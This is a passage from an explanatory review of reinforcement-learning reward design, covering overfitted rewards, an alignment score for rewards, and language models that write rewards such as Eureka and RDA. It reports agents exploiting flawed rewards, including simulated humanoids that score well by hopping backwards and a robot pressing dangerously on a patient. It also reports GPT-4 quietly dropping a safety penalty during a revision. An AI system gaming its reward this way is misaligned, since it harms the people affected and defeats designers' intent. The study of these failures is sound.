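This definition is hard to apply to the participants because they often changed the algorithm and the reward at the same time. Booth and colleagues therefore replaced each participant's algorithm with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C, and retrained agents on every reward that person had tried. They counted the final reward as overfitted if, with at least one of these algorithms, another of the participant's rewards beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

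One of them, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031. Both rewards give much more for eating than for waiting at the water, but the second is roughly a hundred times larger. Neural networks often learn poorly from very large rewards, so the size may explain much of the difference. Booth and colleagues had suspected that large rewards could prevent learning when the learning rate is high.

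The 68% figure shows that participants' final rewards often did worse than their other attempts when the algorithm changed, but it doesn't show that participants had tuned their rewards to their own algorithms. A reward can easily count as overfit without such tuning, because the margin of 20,000 is only four fed steps per episode and each final reward is compared with every other attempt under three algorithms. If someone picked one of four rewards at random, and the three algorithms ranked them in unrelated orders, the chosen reward would be the best under all three only once in 64 times. Participants also had no reason to design for other algorithms, because the bonus depended on a single combination of reward and algorithm.

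The study covers one toy task, and its participants were almost all students with an hour to work on it. Experienced engineers with weeks to work might have noticed an agent that never left the water. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, and they could have used the task metric as the reward. Most practical rewards have more terms, and driving has no agreed metric. The exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks, but the state-scoring error probably does, because it comes from misunderstanding how rewards add up.

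### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

P25 could have caught the error without training an agent, by adding up the reward for one episode of drinking and one of fetching food. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns such comparisons into the score that was 0.67 in the example of the crashing car. It uses the same rank correlation as the study of 5,196 rewards, but applies it to episodes. A person ranks a set of episodes, and the designer calculates the return of each under the proposed reward and discount factor. The score is

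(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Here P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y counts those tied only in the person's ranking. Twelve episodes form 66 pairs, so with no ties, a reward that reverses the person's order for 16 pairs scores (50 − 16)/66 = 0.52. Under P25's reward, an episode of drinking and an episode of fetching food from nine steps away would usually be one of the reversed pairs.

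In an endless task, potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if both episodes in each pair start from the same state. But a high score doesn't mean that an agent can learn from the reward. Without discounting, the sparse reward in Hungry Thirsty always scores 1, even if a particular algorithm can't learn from it. The score can therefore reveal that a reward misrepresents the task, but not that it is overfit to an algorithm.

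Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helped people choose rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Eleven practitioners saw two rewards at a time and had to pick the one that better matched a ranking of 12 episodes. The ranking was presented as an expert's but came from the task metric. Each participant made four choices with the rewards alone, four with the score added, and four with the score and a plot of the rankings.

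With the rewards alone, participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time with the score and 95% with both the score and the plot. The average workload they reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the rewards alone to 1.96 with the score and 1.83 with both. They also seemed to decide faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the episodes.

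The poor result without the score is striking because most of the choices had a large effect. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with fewer than two fed steps per episode, while agents trained on the better one averaged between about 30 and 52. One pair differed in a single number:

| Reward | Average fed steps per episode after training |
|---|---|
| [−5.0, 0, 3.25, 5.0] | 31.6 |
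| [−5.0, 1.5, 3.25, 5.0] | 1.2 |

The second reward differs only in giving the agent 1.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, the same kind of bonus that kept P25's agent at the water.

The test conditions favoured the score. It was based on a ranking that matched the true metric exactly, whereas a real expert would make mistakes, and participants only had to choose between two finished rewards. The 12 episodes also came from a single layout with food and water in adjacent corners, the kind in which 83% of the rewards in the earlier study were valid. The score can reveal failures in harder layouts only if the designer includes episodes from them. The choice of episodes affects the score even within one layout. Scores from sets of 12 had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 episodes, compared with 0.93 for sets of 25.

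Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asking 11 practitioners to tune all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of clips, and every participant saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see how much reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the alignment score, updated after every change.

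Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's standard error is 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person's weights had worked, that group's average would have doubled.

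Tuning was still slow with the score: participants who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth approximation, so that a program could adjust the weights to raise the score. Using the same 148 judgements, the program found weights that led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as often as the weights chosen by participants who had the score. Lunar Lander's built-in reward, which its designers had tuned by hand, led to a successful landing every time.

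## Rewards written by language models

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the reward. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model does this work. The model writes the reward as a short program, which a person can read and edit, unlike a progress reward learned by a neural network. Agents trained on these rewards often perform better than agents trained on human-written ones. But these systems don't remove human bias, because people still describe the task and choose the measure of success, and the model learned to write code from human examples.

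### How the loop works

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the process into five stages:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and often the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It writes one or more candidate reward functions.
2. The system checks that each candidate runs. Some methods also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
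3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate.
4. The system evaluates each agent, using the task metric or a judgement of its behaviour on video.
5. The system keeps the best candidate or candidates. The language model receives their code and results, and writes the next batch.

Full training takes the most computation, so some systems try to avoid it for poor candidates. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, screens candidates first with analytical rules and then with trial runs that need little computation. Only candidates that pass both go on to full training.

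### How often Eureka matched or beat human designers

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks. It ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards. After each round, GPT-4 received the best candidate's code and a record of how the task metric and each reward term had changed during training.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure includes ties. Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, or 24 of 29 overall. They also report an average improvement of 52%, calculated after limiting each task's score to between 0 and 3 because a few results were extreme.

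Eureka could choose from up to 400 candidate rewards per task by their scores on the task metric, while the human side had only the reward supplied with the task. But the training algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which favoured them. The result shows that a large automated search usually does at least as well as an expert's finished reward, but not that GPT-4 is better than an expert at writing a single reward.

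### What the low correlations mean

Ma and colleagues also asked whether Eureka was just rewriting the human rewards. For the nine tasks in the first collection, they computed both rewards at every step an agent experienced while training on a Eureka reward, then correlated the two. Most Eureka rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and performed better. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. It was negative in two of the successful cases, at −0.26 for turning an object in a robot hand and −0.30 for opening a cabinet drawer.

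Two rewards can have a low correlation and still favour the same behaviour, so this isn't direct evidence that the human terms were holding agents back. Suppose an agent starts 10 metres from its goal and covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres in four steps. A reward for progress gives it 4, 3, 2 and 1. A reward equal to minus the remaining distance gives it −6, −3, −1 and 0. The correlation is −0.98, yet in an endless task with discounting, these two rewards rank policies in the same order, as the distance rewards for the robot arms did.

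The drawer reward also contains terms that a human designer might well have written. It sums three terms, which reward bringing the gripper to the handle, having both fingers at the handle, and opening the drawer. The third term, e²⁰ˣ for a drawer open by x, stands out for its size. At x = 0.39, the threshold for success, it is about 2,440, while the other two can't exceed 2 in total. The reward therefore guides the gripper to the handle at first, but the gripper's position hardly matters once the drawer is well open.

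*A Bird's-Eye View* used a better measure of similarity, called EPIC distance, which removes any potential-based shaping before comparing two rewards. If ρ is the correlation that remains, the distance is

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones about 0.71. On ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, rewards from three automated methods, including Eureka, were at a distance of about 0.2 from the human-written reward (a correlation of 0.92), compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four simpler control tasks, the distances were larger, between 0.3 and 0.45, but still well below the 0.74 for random rewards.

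These tasks differ from Eureka's original ones, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the rewards. The model may have seen the human rewards in training, since they are public. But machine-written rewards can closely resemble human ones when the comparison ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. How closely a reward resembled the human one had almost no relation to how well its agents scored, so these results don't show that human-written reward terms held agents back.

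### Pouring from a kettle

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human reward to improve. In one task, two robot hands had to pour from a kettle into a bucket. The human reward penalised the distance from each hand to its handle. Once both hands were close enough, it added

0.5 − 2d

where d is the distance between the kettle's spout and the bucket's handle. Agents succeeded 11% of the time. After Eureka's revision, they succeeded 91% of the time.

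The revised reward kept the distances and the rule for when both hands were close enough, but changed the constants. The pouring term became 5(1 − 2d), and the penalties for the hands' distances fell to less than a third of their former strength. The original pouring term is negative whenever d is more than 0.25, so an agent could lose reward by bringing its second hand into range. During training on the human reward, the left hand stayed slightly out of range on average. The revised term is negative only when d is more than 0.5, which may explain much of the improvement, although no experiment tested this change separately.

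Eureka improved the human reward on every task in this experiment. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. If so, automation mainly corrects the weights and formulas. Eureka's kettle reward kept the designer's idea that each hand should hold its own handle before pouring.

### Mistakes that language models repeat

Language models make some of the same mistakes as human designers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a reward that gave an agent 0.02 for every step forward in a grid world where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. The agent walked in circles, like the simulated bicycle, and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

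The same paper compared human-written and machine-written rewards against no shaping. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the machine-written rewards, and PPO trained ten agents in each condition. The table gives final success rates for four of the tasks.

| Task | No shaping | Human-written | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2% | 100% | 58% | 98% |
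| Find a key and get through a locked door in a corridor | 12% | 29% | 31% | 87% |
| Cross a gap in a line of lava | 64% | 63% | 38% | 54% |
| Find the goal among four rooms | 27% | 18% | 20% | 23% |

In the two tasks with keys, shaping helped whether a person or a language model wrote it. In the four rooms, agents did best without shaping, although the gap between 27% and 23% could be due to chance. In the corridor, the human reward more than doubled the success rate compared with no shaping, but the model's reward did much better still, so the human reward was far from the best available.

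Language models wrote better first rewards when the prompt fully described the simulator and warned of common mistakes. With that prompt, Claude Opus 5's first rewards reached 91% and 84% on the two tasks with keys, and its revised rewards reached 99.9% on both. However, across three language models, none of the six comparisons between first and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

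Feedback can also make a reward worse. The system warned the language model of "reward hacking" whenever an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. The simulated running tasks had no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every round. The model then removed reward terms that were helping.

### Assumptions that the model adds

When a language model writes a reward, it can add assumptions about how the task should be done. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses a vision-language model to analyze videos of the trained agents and suggest changes to the reward. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to a goal. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package, while the one trained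 with an early version of RDA's reward leaned its torso against the package to push it to the goal.

RDA treated the leaning as a failure and multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

A robot that pushes with one hand or its torso now earns nothing for moving the package, though the instruction in this example doesn't mention hands. RDA added the requirement to use both hands when it split the instruction into seven subtasks. The torso push kept contact with the package from behind, so it arguably did what the instruction asked.

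With the revised reward, the robot's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. However, another vision-language model gave these scores, and it may be biased toward the same ways of pushing a package as RDA. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, but RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly lower than Eureka's.

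RDA's rewards can also create local optima. In a basketball task, Lee and colleagues consistently found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from exploring how to throw it. The human-written reward for grasping a brick had similarly kept a robot arm from trying to stack it.

### Six methods and 30 design choices

By 2026, researchers had published many versions of the loop, which were hard to compare because they used different models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View* introduced a benchmark called BIRD, which implements 14 methods in a common framework. The experiments compared six of them:

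| Method | How it chooses and revises rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the best-scoring reward and revises it |
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards, and alters or combines good ones within each group |
| RF-Agent | Searches a tree of earlier rewards, so it can return to an older branch |
| R* | Moves terms from one reward to another and adjusts their numbers |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and checks it against recorded attempts before training |
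| RDA | Chooses rewards by a vision-language model's judgement of videos |

The comparison covered 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five standard control tasks, four in which a robot assists a patient, and two with a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

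BIRD then tested 30 design choices by turning each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the agent that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work.

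The other 26 choices showed no clear benefit. They included giving the language model advice on reward design, showing it the simulator's source code, splitting the task into subtasks, and reporting how each term in the reward behaved. Ma and colleagues had found that removing the last of these from Eureka lowered its average score by 28.6%. BIRD used nine tasks and five runs per condition, so it could have missed modest benefits, but its results suggest that a choice that helps one system may not help another.

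After trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, the team added five simple choices to RDA, and the combination outperformed the original RDA. A version that selected rewards by a numerical score instead of video ranked first overall. Both results held on tasks the team had not used for development.

### Later rounds mostly change the weights

Scores improved less with each round of revision. *A Bird's-Eye View* attributes this to the form of the rewards. Most are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights instead of changing the structure.

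The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On the Meta-World tasks, the average distance between the generated and human-written rewards rose by at most 0.06 over five rounds, so revision changed little by this measure. In another test, Eureka generated 16 candidates per search, and the number of rounds varied. On seven of ten tasks, it made little difference whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised one reward repeatedly. On the other three, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback sometimes helped.

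If later rounds mostly adjust weights, the assumptions in the first draft will tend to remain. A mistaken idea about which subgoals matter, or in what order, is more likely to be given a smaller weight than to be removed. RDA's rule about using both hands is an exception because it changed the reward's structure, but it also made the reward more restrictive.

Human assumptions can also re-enter when the system chooses which rewards to keep. In BIRD, four of the six methods select candidates by a measure that comes with the task. On the humanoid, patient-assistance and standard control tasks, this measure is the human-written reference reward. These methods never show the language model the reference reward's code, but they keep a candidate only if the agent trained with it scores well on the reference reward.

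### High scores without walking

To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two people rated 257 video clips of trained agents. They judged whether each agent had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. Both had co-written the paper and knew the study's purpose, but they could not see which method had produced each clip.

The humanoid tasks were walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for these tasks were the lowest possible, so this doesn't show that high-scoring policies were especially unnatural. The raters also gave the humanoids an average of only 0.10 out of 1 for completing the task. They mostly thought the robots weren't walking or crawling at all, which is a more basic failure than moving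 unnaturally.

The team then wrote two policies by hand to check whether the reference rewards were at fault. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the high-scoring learned policies. So the loophole was in the human-written reference rewards. Any search that selected candidates by these rewards could favour such behaviour.

The problem was less common across all the tasks. Of the 75 clips that the raters judged to show a largely completed task, only 11 looked clearly unnatural. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (a rank correlation of 0.54 on the 17 clips both rated) than about completion (0.83 on 24 clips). These samples are small, but we would expect lower agreement if naturalness is partly a matter of taste.

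In the most worrying example, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg. *A Bird's-Eye View* notes that this would be enough to cause severe pain.

The reference reward includes terms for force, but a brief danger may barely change the total over 1,000 steps. If a robot earned nothing on one dangerous step and full reward on the other 999, its total would fall by only 0.1%. This behaviour did score poorly on the simulator's separate measure of patients' preferences.

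Asking for natural motion might not have prevented the injury either. Contact force is hard to see on video, and a gentle-looking movement can press too hard. On the patient-assistance tasks, the raters' judgements of completion had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark score, partly because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching its target.

### Preferences and requirements

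A designer who rewards natural motion has a bias about how to do the task, but without that reward the robot may hop backwards or hurt someone. The choice is difficult partly because "natural" covers both personal preferences and requirements that the task metric omits. One way to separate them is to ask what harm would follow if the agent scored perfectly on the task metric but ignored a given condition. The answers below are judgements, and some depend on how people will use the robot.

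| Condition | Harm if the agent ignores it | Preference or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the force on a patient below a safe limit | Pain or injury | Requirement |
| Don't overwork the motors | Damage to a real robot | Requirement outside simulation |
| Don't throw the package | Possible damage to the contents | Requirement if the contents are fragile |
| Push the package with both hands | None, if it arrives safely | Preference |
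| Face forwards while walking | None in a simulator that supplies the whole state, but a real robot may need to see ahead | Depends on the robot |
| Keep the torso upright while running | None, if the robot stays balanced | Preference |

Preferences can reduce performance. The MIT Humanoid, for example, ran worse when its upright-torso term had a heavy weight. Ma and colleagues found a milder effect when a person gave Eureka written feedback on another running humanoid. The first version squat-jumped, and the person asked for forward running. The second walked like a duck and the third hopped on one foot, and after each the person asked for upright running. The final robot was slower than the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward, but most of the 20 students who compared videos of the two preferred it. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. If they are right,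 the feedback supplied a requirement as well as a preference, but the students' votes don't distinguish between the two.

Simulated scores can also miss requirements that matter on a real robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) adapted Eureka for real robots in *DrEureka*. They point out that an agent can often raise its simulated score by overworking its motors, and a search guided by that score will favour rewards that allow this. They therefore told the language model to include safety terms, such as terms for smooth and stable motion. Their four-legged robot walked 34% faster on real ground than one trained with a human-designed setup. But the language model also chose how to vary the simulator's physics during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the safety terms alone.

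A reward term can narrow exploration even when it represents a genuine requirement. *DrEureka* warns that a safety term that outweighs the others can make a robot too cautious, much as a large crash penalty can teach a car to stay parked.

A requirement can also disappear during revision. When the person training the running humanoid asked GPT-4 to revise the reward to stop the hopping, it removed the low-torso penalty it had added one round earlier. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore it. An automated search would have kept the new version if it scored well, because the task metric measured only forward speed.

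## How to design and test a reward for a sparse task

A designer with a sparse task can avoid many of the failures described so far by working in a sensible order. The steps that take the least effort come first, because some of them can show that the task needs no shaping. The order is a matter of judgement, but most of the steps have some evidence behind them.

| Step | Main cost | What supports it |
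|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the task metric and the hard requirements, apart from the reward | Time, and arguments about what counts as success | Judgement, informed by the driving audit and by simulated robots that scored well without walking |
| 2. Measure the goal-hit rate | About an hour of robot time | Experiments, though the threshold comes from one study |
| 3. If the rate is too low, compare ways to raise it | Depends on the option | Separate experiments on each option; the order of preference is judgement |
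| 4. If shaping is needed, choose its form | A reliable measure of progress | A proof for potentials, and a few experiments on fading |
| 5. Test the reward before and after training | Minutes before, many training runs after | Arithmetic before, experiments after; how much testing is enough is judgement |

In the constructed example used throughout these steps, a simulated mobile robot has to push a box to a mark 1 m away, on the other side of a barrier. The only route runs 2.5 m along the barrier, 1 m round its open end and 2.5 m back, or 6 m in all. The robot takes five steps a second and moves 0.1 m per step. It needs 10 steps to reach the box and 10 more at each of the two corners to get behind the box again, so a good delivery takes 90 steps. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. The scores below are calculated from these figures, but the hit counts and training results are made up to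 show how to read such numbers.

### Step 1: the metric and the requirements

Besides the task metric, the designer should list the hard requirements, meaning conditions that success at the task cannot offset. If a requirement is only one term in a weighted sum, the agent can violate it and make up the lost reward through other terms. The simulated robot that pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm still earned at least 75% of its reference reward.

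In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) likewise advises designers to start from a measurable objective and to track success and constraint violations as well as total return. This is practical advice rather than an experimental result.

For the box, the metric is the share of 200 test episodes in which the box ends within 10 cm of the mark. The requirement is that the robot never hits the barrier at more than 0.2 m/s. The designer can build this into the controller as a speed limit near the barrier, or count violations and reject any policy that has one. Counting can miss rare violations, though, since even with none in 200 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

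### Step 2: the goal-hit rate

Next, the designer runs the untrained policy on the sparse task and counts successes. Vasan and colleagues considered 10 successes in 20,000 steps enough for their algorithm. If successes are independent, a count of 10 is consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 per 20,000 steps, so a designer who counts 8 or 12 should measure for longer.

The box robot never delivers the box in 100 full-length attempts, which total 20,000 steps and would take 67 minutes on a real robot. If the true average were 10 deliveries per test, fewer than one test in 20,000 would end with none, so the delivery rate is clearly too low. Counting other events helps to locate the difficulty. The robot touches the box in 38 attempts and moves it more than half a metre in 6, but never gets it past the end of the barrier.

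The designer can first try replacing the reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every step. This adds no assumption about how to do the task, but if an attempt can end in failure, the designer must also penalize failing. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared the two rewards on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Q-learning was faster with the step penalty, as Koenig and Simmons had predicted.

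Sowerby and colleagues relate learning speed to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. A larger gap makes the best action easier to identify despite errors in the value estimates. At γ = 0.95, the smallest gap in the chain was 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1 and 0.0485 with a step penalty of 1. The second gap is about 20 times the first, a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because the step penalty ranks policies exactly as a goal reward of 20 would. The gap therefore partly reflects the size of the reward. Optimistic starting estimates also affect learning speed, as they did in the maze.

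A step penalty alone is unlikely to be enough for the box. A 20 m² room divided into 10 cm squares has 2,000 possible positions each for the robot and the box, or 4 million combinations. At five steps a second, visiting each combination once would take more than nine days.

### Step 3: ways to get the first successes

| Option | What it assumes | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easier starts | Someone can place the robot and objects near success, and skills learned there help from the real start | Time for resets; too little practice from the real start |
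| Demonstrations | A person or an existing controller can already do the task | Operator time; learning may stay close to the demonstrated method |
| Relabelled goals (hindsight replay) | A failed attempt would have been a success for some other goal | Little to learn if the object never moves |
| Exploration bonuses | Something new is likely to be useful, and the designer can define "new" | Time spent on irrelevant novelty; possibly a different best policy |
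| Shaping | The designer can measure progress correctly, even on a detour | A changed optimum, a local optimum or an overfitted reward |

The first three options are worth trying before the last two because they need not add anything to the reward, so they don't penalise a better method that the robot finds later. However, each option depends on an assumption that may not hold. If nobody can steer the robot through the task, it has no demonstrations to learn from, and a real box has to be moved back to a chosen starting point.

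Lee warns that moving from easier starts to harder ones too quickly can leave the agent without useful feedback, and that dropping the easy ones entirely can make it forget how to handle them. The final training conditions should also include those in which the robot will work.

Exploration bonuses need particular care because an agent rewarded for surprise may watch a source of random noise forever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Bahrpeyma describes several ways to correct a bonus so that it doesn't change which policy is best. One of these, ADOPS, kept the benefit of the bonus in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than having no bonus.

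The box designer has no operator, and relabelling would teach the robot to push the box around on the near side of the barrier, since the box never gets past it. But the simulator can place the box anywhere, so the designer starts half the episodes with the box at a random point on the last part of the route. The goal-hit count rises from 0 to 14. After training on the sparse reward, the robot delivers the box from its real starting position in 35% of test episodes, which is a large improvement but not enough.

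### Step 4: the form of the shaping term

Potential-based shaping is the best default because of its guarantee, but the designer still has to find a potential that guides the agent well. The box designer has a map, so the potential is minus the length of the box's remaining route, in metres. The designer also subtracts the distance from the robot to the box, because the robot often failed to touch the box. At the start, the box has 6 metres to travel and the robot is 1 metre from the box, so the potential is −6 − 1 = −7.

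Subgoal rewards also need care, because they can slow learning. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of their chain. When every subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, which partly offsets discounting.

The experiment's rising rewards came from a program that already had the best policy and the outcome of every action. The result therefore supports the general principle, but a designer with a new task could not use the same program to set the numbers. Results from rewarding every state also ranged from very good to very poor, depending on the values, so making a reward denser is not enough by itself.

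#### Fading the term out

A designer who doubts a shaping term can reduce its weight as training goes on. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying a potential-based term by a falling weight does not automatically keep the guarantee. If wₖ is the weight at step k, the correct form is

F = γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s)

and not wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. In the correct form, the weight belongs to the potential, so each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same weight, and the two cancel. In the other form, each visit to a state after the first step leaves a remainder of (wₖ₋₁ − wₖ)Φ(s), the fall in weight times the potential.

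This remainder is tiny if the weight falls from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps. If the weight drops to 0 in the middle of an episode, the remainder is the whole potential, added to the reward once. For the box, that could make two policies differ by several points. The simplest precaution is to change the weight only between episodes, so that each episode has an ordinary fixed potential. None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's classification uses the correct pairing.

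In an early experiment, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to reach for a block, switching abruptly from a dense reward to a sparse one. The dense reward depended on the block's position as estimated by a neural network from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. After a set number of episodes, the arm received a reward only for touching the block.

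With the camera correctly aligned, the arm succeeded 95% of the time with the sparse reward alone and 100% with either the dense reward or the switch. Luo and colleagues then turned the camera by 5° and 10° without retraining the network. Success fell to 50% and 33% with the sparse reward but stayed near 100% with the switch. In a lifting task with the aligned camera, the arm succeeded 99% of the time with the switch, 65% with the dense reward and 60% with the supposedly sparse one.

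These figures are weaker evidence for fading than they first appear. The reaching results come from three runs per condition, all in simulation. The "sparse" lifting reward also gave the arm reward for touching and grasping the block. Most importantly, a dense reward calculated from the block's true position did at least as well as the switch, so the switch corrected errors in measuring the distance. The experiment did not test whether fading corrects a mistaken idea about how to do the task.

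Lee recommends tapering a dense reward gradually, because abrupt changes can disturb the agent's value estimates. Luo and colleagues switched abruptly and still succeeded, so the best speed is an open question. Bahrpeyma also found no general rule for how quickly a shaping term should change.

#### Letting results adjust the term

Adaptive methods change the shaping term according to what happens in training. Hu and colleagues, whose 2020 work Bahrpeyma reviews, train the agent on the shaped reward while a second process adjusts the weight of the shaping term to improve the task's own reward. In their experiments, this process learned to use helpful shaping and ignore harmful shaping. The drawback is a second optimisation on top of the first, and its measurements vary with the random seed.

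Methods that adapt their shaping also tend to lack a guarantee that they preserve the best policy. None of the 21 entries in Bahrpeyma's main comparison both chose its shaping by measured performance and had such a guarantee. A method could in principle do both, for example by adjusting only a potential function.

A claimed guarantee can also be wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential that changes over time, and claimed that this would not affect the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that it could, and that correcting the method removed much of its benefit. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead uses the advice to influence which action the agent picks, with this influence fading to zero.

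### Guarantees with stored experience and rescaled rewards

Algorithms such as DDPG and SAC learn from past steps stored in a replay buffer. The stored shaping rewards stay correct unless the potential changes, in which case the designer has to decide what to do with rewards calculated from an old potential.

Suppose that state A had a potential of −4 and state B had −3 when the robot went from A to B and back. Later, an update halves both, to −2 and −1.5. Ignoring discounting, there are three ways to treat the stored steps:

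- Keeping the original rewards gives 1 for the step to B and −1 for the step back, so the loop earns 0.
- Recalculating both potentials gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the loop also earns 0.
- Updating only the potential of the state the robot arrives in gives −1.5 + 4 = 2.5 and −2 + 3 = 1, so the loop earns 3.5.

The last method breaks the guarantee and rewards the agent for going in circles. Bahrpeyma finds the other two defensible but imperfect. If the old rewards are kept, they still cancel along the original route, but a training batch mixes steps from many different potentials. Recalculating everything gives a valid fixed potential for the moment, but the problem changes again at the next update. In both cases the agent's value estimates have to keep adjusting to changing rewards, which the theorem does not cover.

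Bahrpeyma found no controlled experiment that compares these choices. Müller and Kudenko claim a guarantee for a 2026 system that learns its potential from a vision-language model, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm it because their description doesn't make clear how they recalculate stored rewards. PPO avoids the problem of recalculating stored rewards because it learns only from recent attempts, but a changing reward can still disturb its estimates.

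Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range, raises a separate problem. Bahrpeyma warns that normalising the combined reward can change how much the shaping counts relative to the task reward. The details depend on the method:

- Dividing every reward by the same fixed number is harmless.
- Dividing by a running estimate gives neighbouring steps different scales, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly.
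- Subtracting the average reward adds a constant to every step, which is unsafe if reaching the goal ends the episode.
- Clipping large rewards can shrink the reward for success while leaving small shaping rewards unchanged.

The safest choice is a fixed potential and a fixed scale. If either has to change during training, the designer should log the task reward and the shaping term separately, before any rescaling.

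### ExploRS: shaping from the agent's own attempts

A designer who cannot write a useful potential might let the agent learn its own shaping term. But if that term depends on earlier successes, it can't help the agent find the first one. In 2022, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, addressed this by adding an exploration bonus. Their method, ExploRS, trains the agent on

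task reward + learned reward + visit bonus

The visit bonus for a state is

B = λ / √[(λ/B_max)² + n]

where n counts earlier visits to that state or to similar ones. With λ and B_max both set to 1, a new state earns 1, a state with 3 earlier visits earns 0.5, and one with 99 earns 0.1. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent trains on the sum of the three rewards.
2. It makes new attempts, and the system records the original task reward from each step onwards.
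3. If an action led to more task reward than the agent usually gets from that state, the system raises the learned reward for that action relative to the alternatives. If it led to less, the system lowers it.
4. The system updates the visit counts.

Devidze and colleagues proved how much the combination helps a simplified learner on a chain of states. The goal lies at the right-hand end, n₁ places from the start, and an empty branch of n₂ places leads left. For n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, the number of steps needed to learn the best policy is:

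| Reward | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | At least 2 to the power n₁ − 1, on average | At least 524,288 |
| With the learned reward | At least 2 to the power n₁ − 1, on average | At least 524,288 |
| With the visit bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| With both | At most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | At most 62 |

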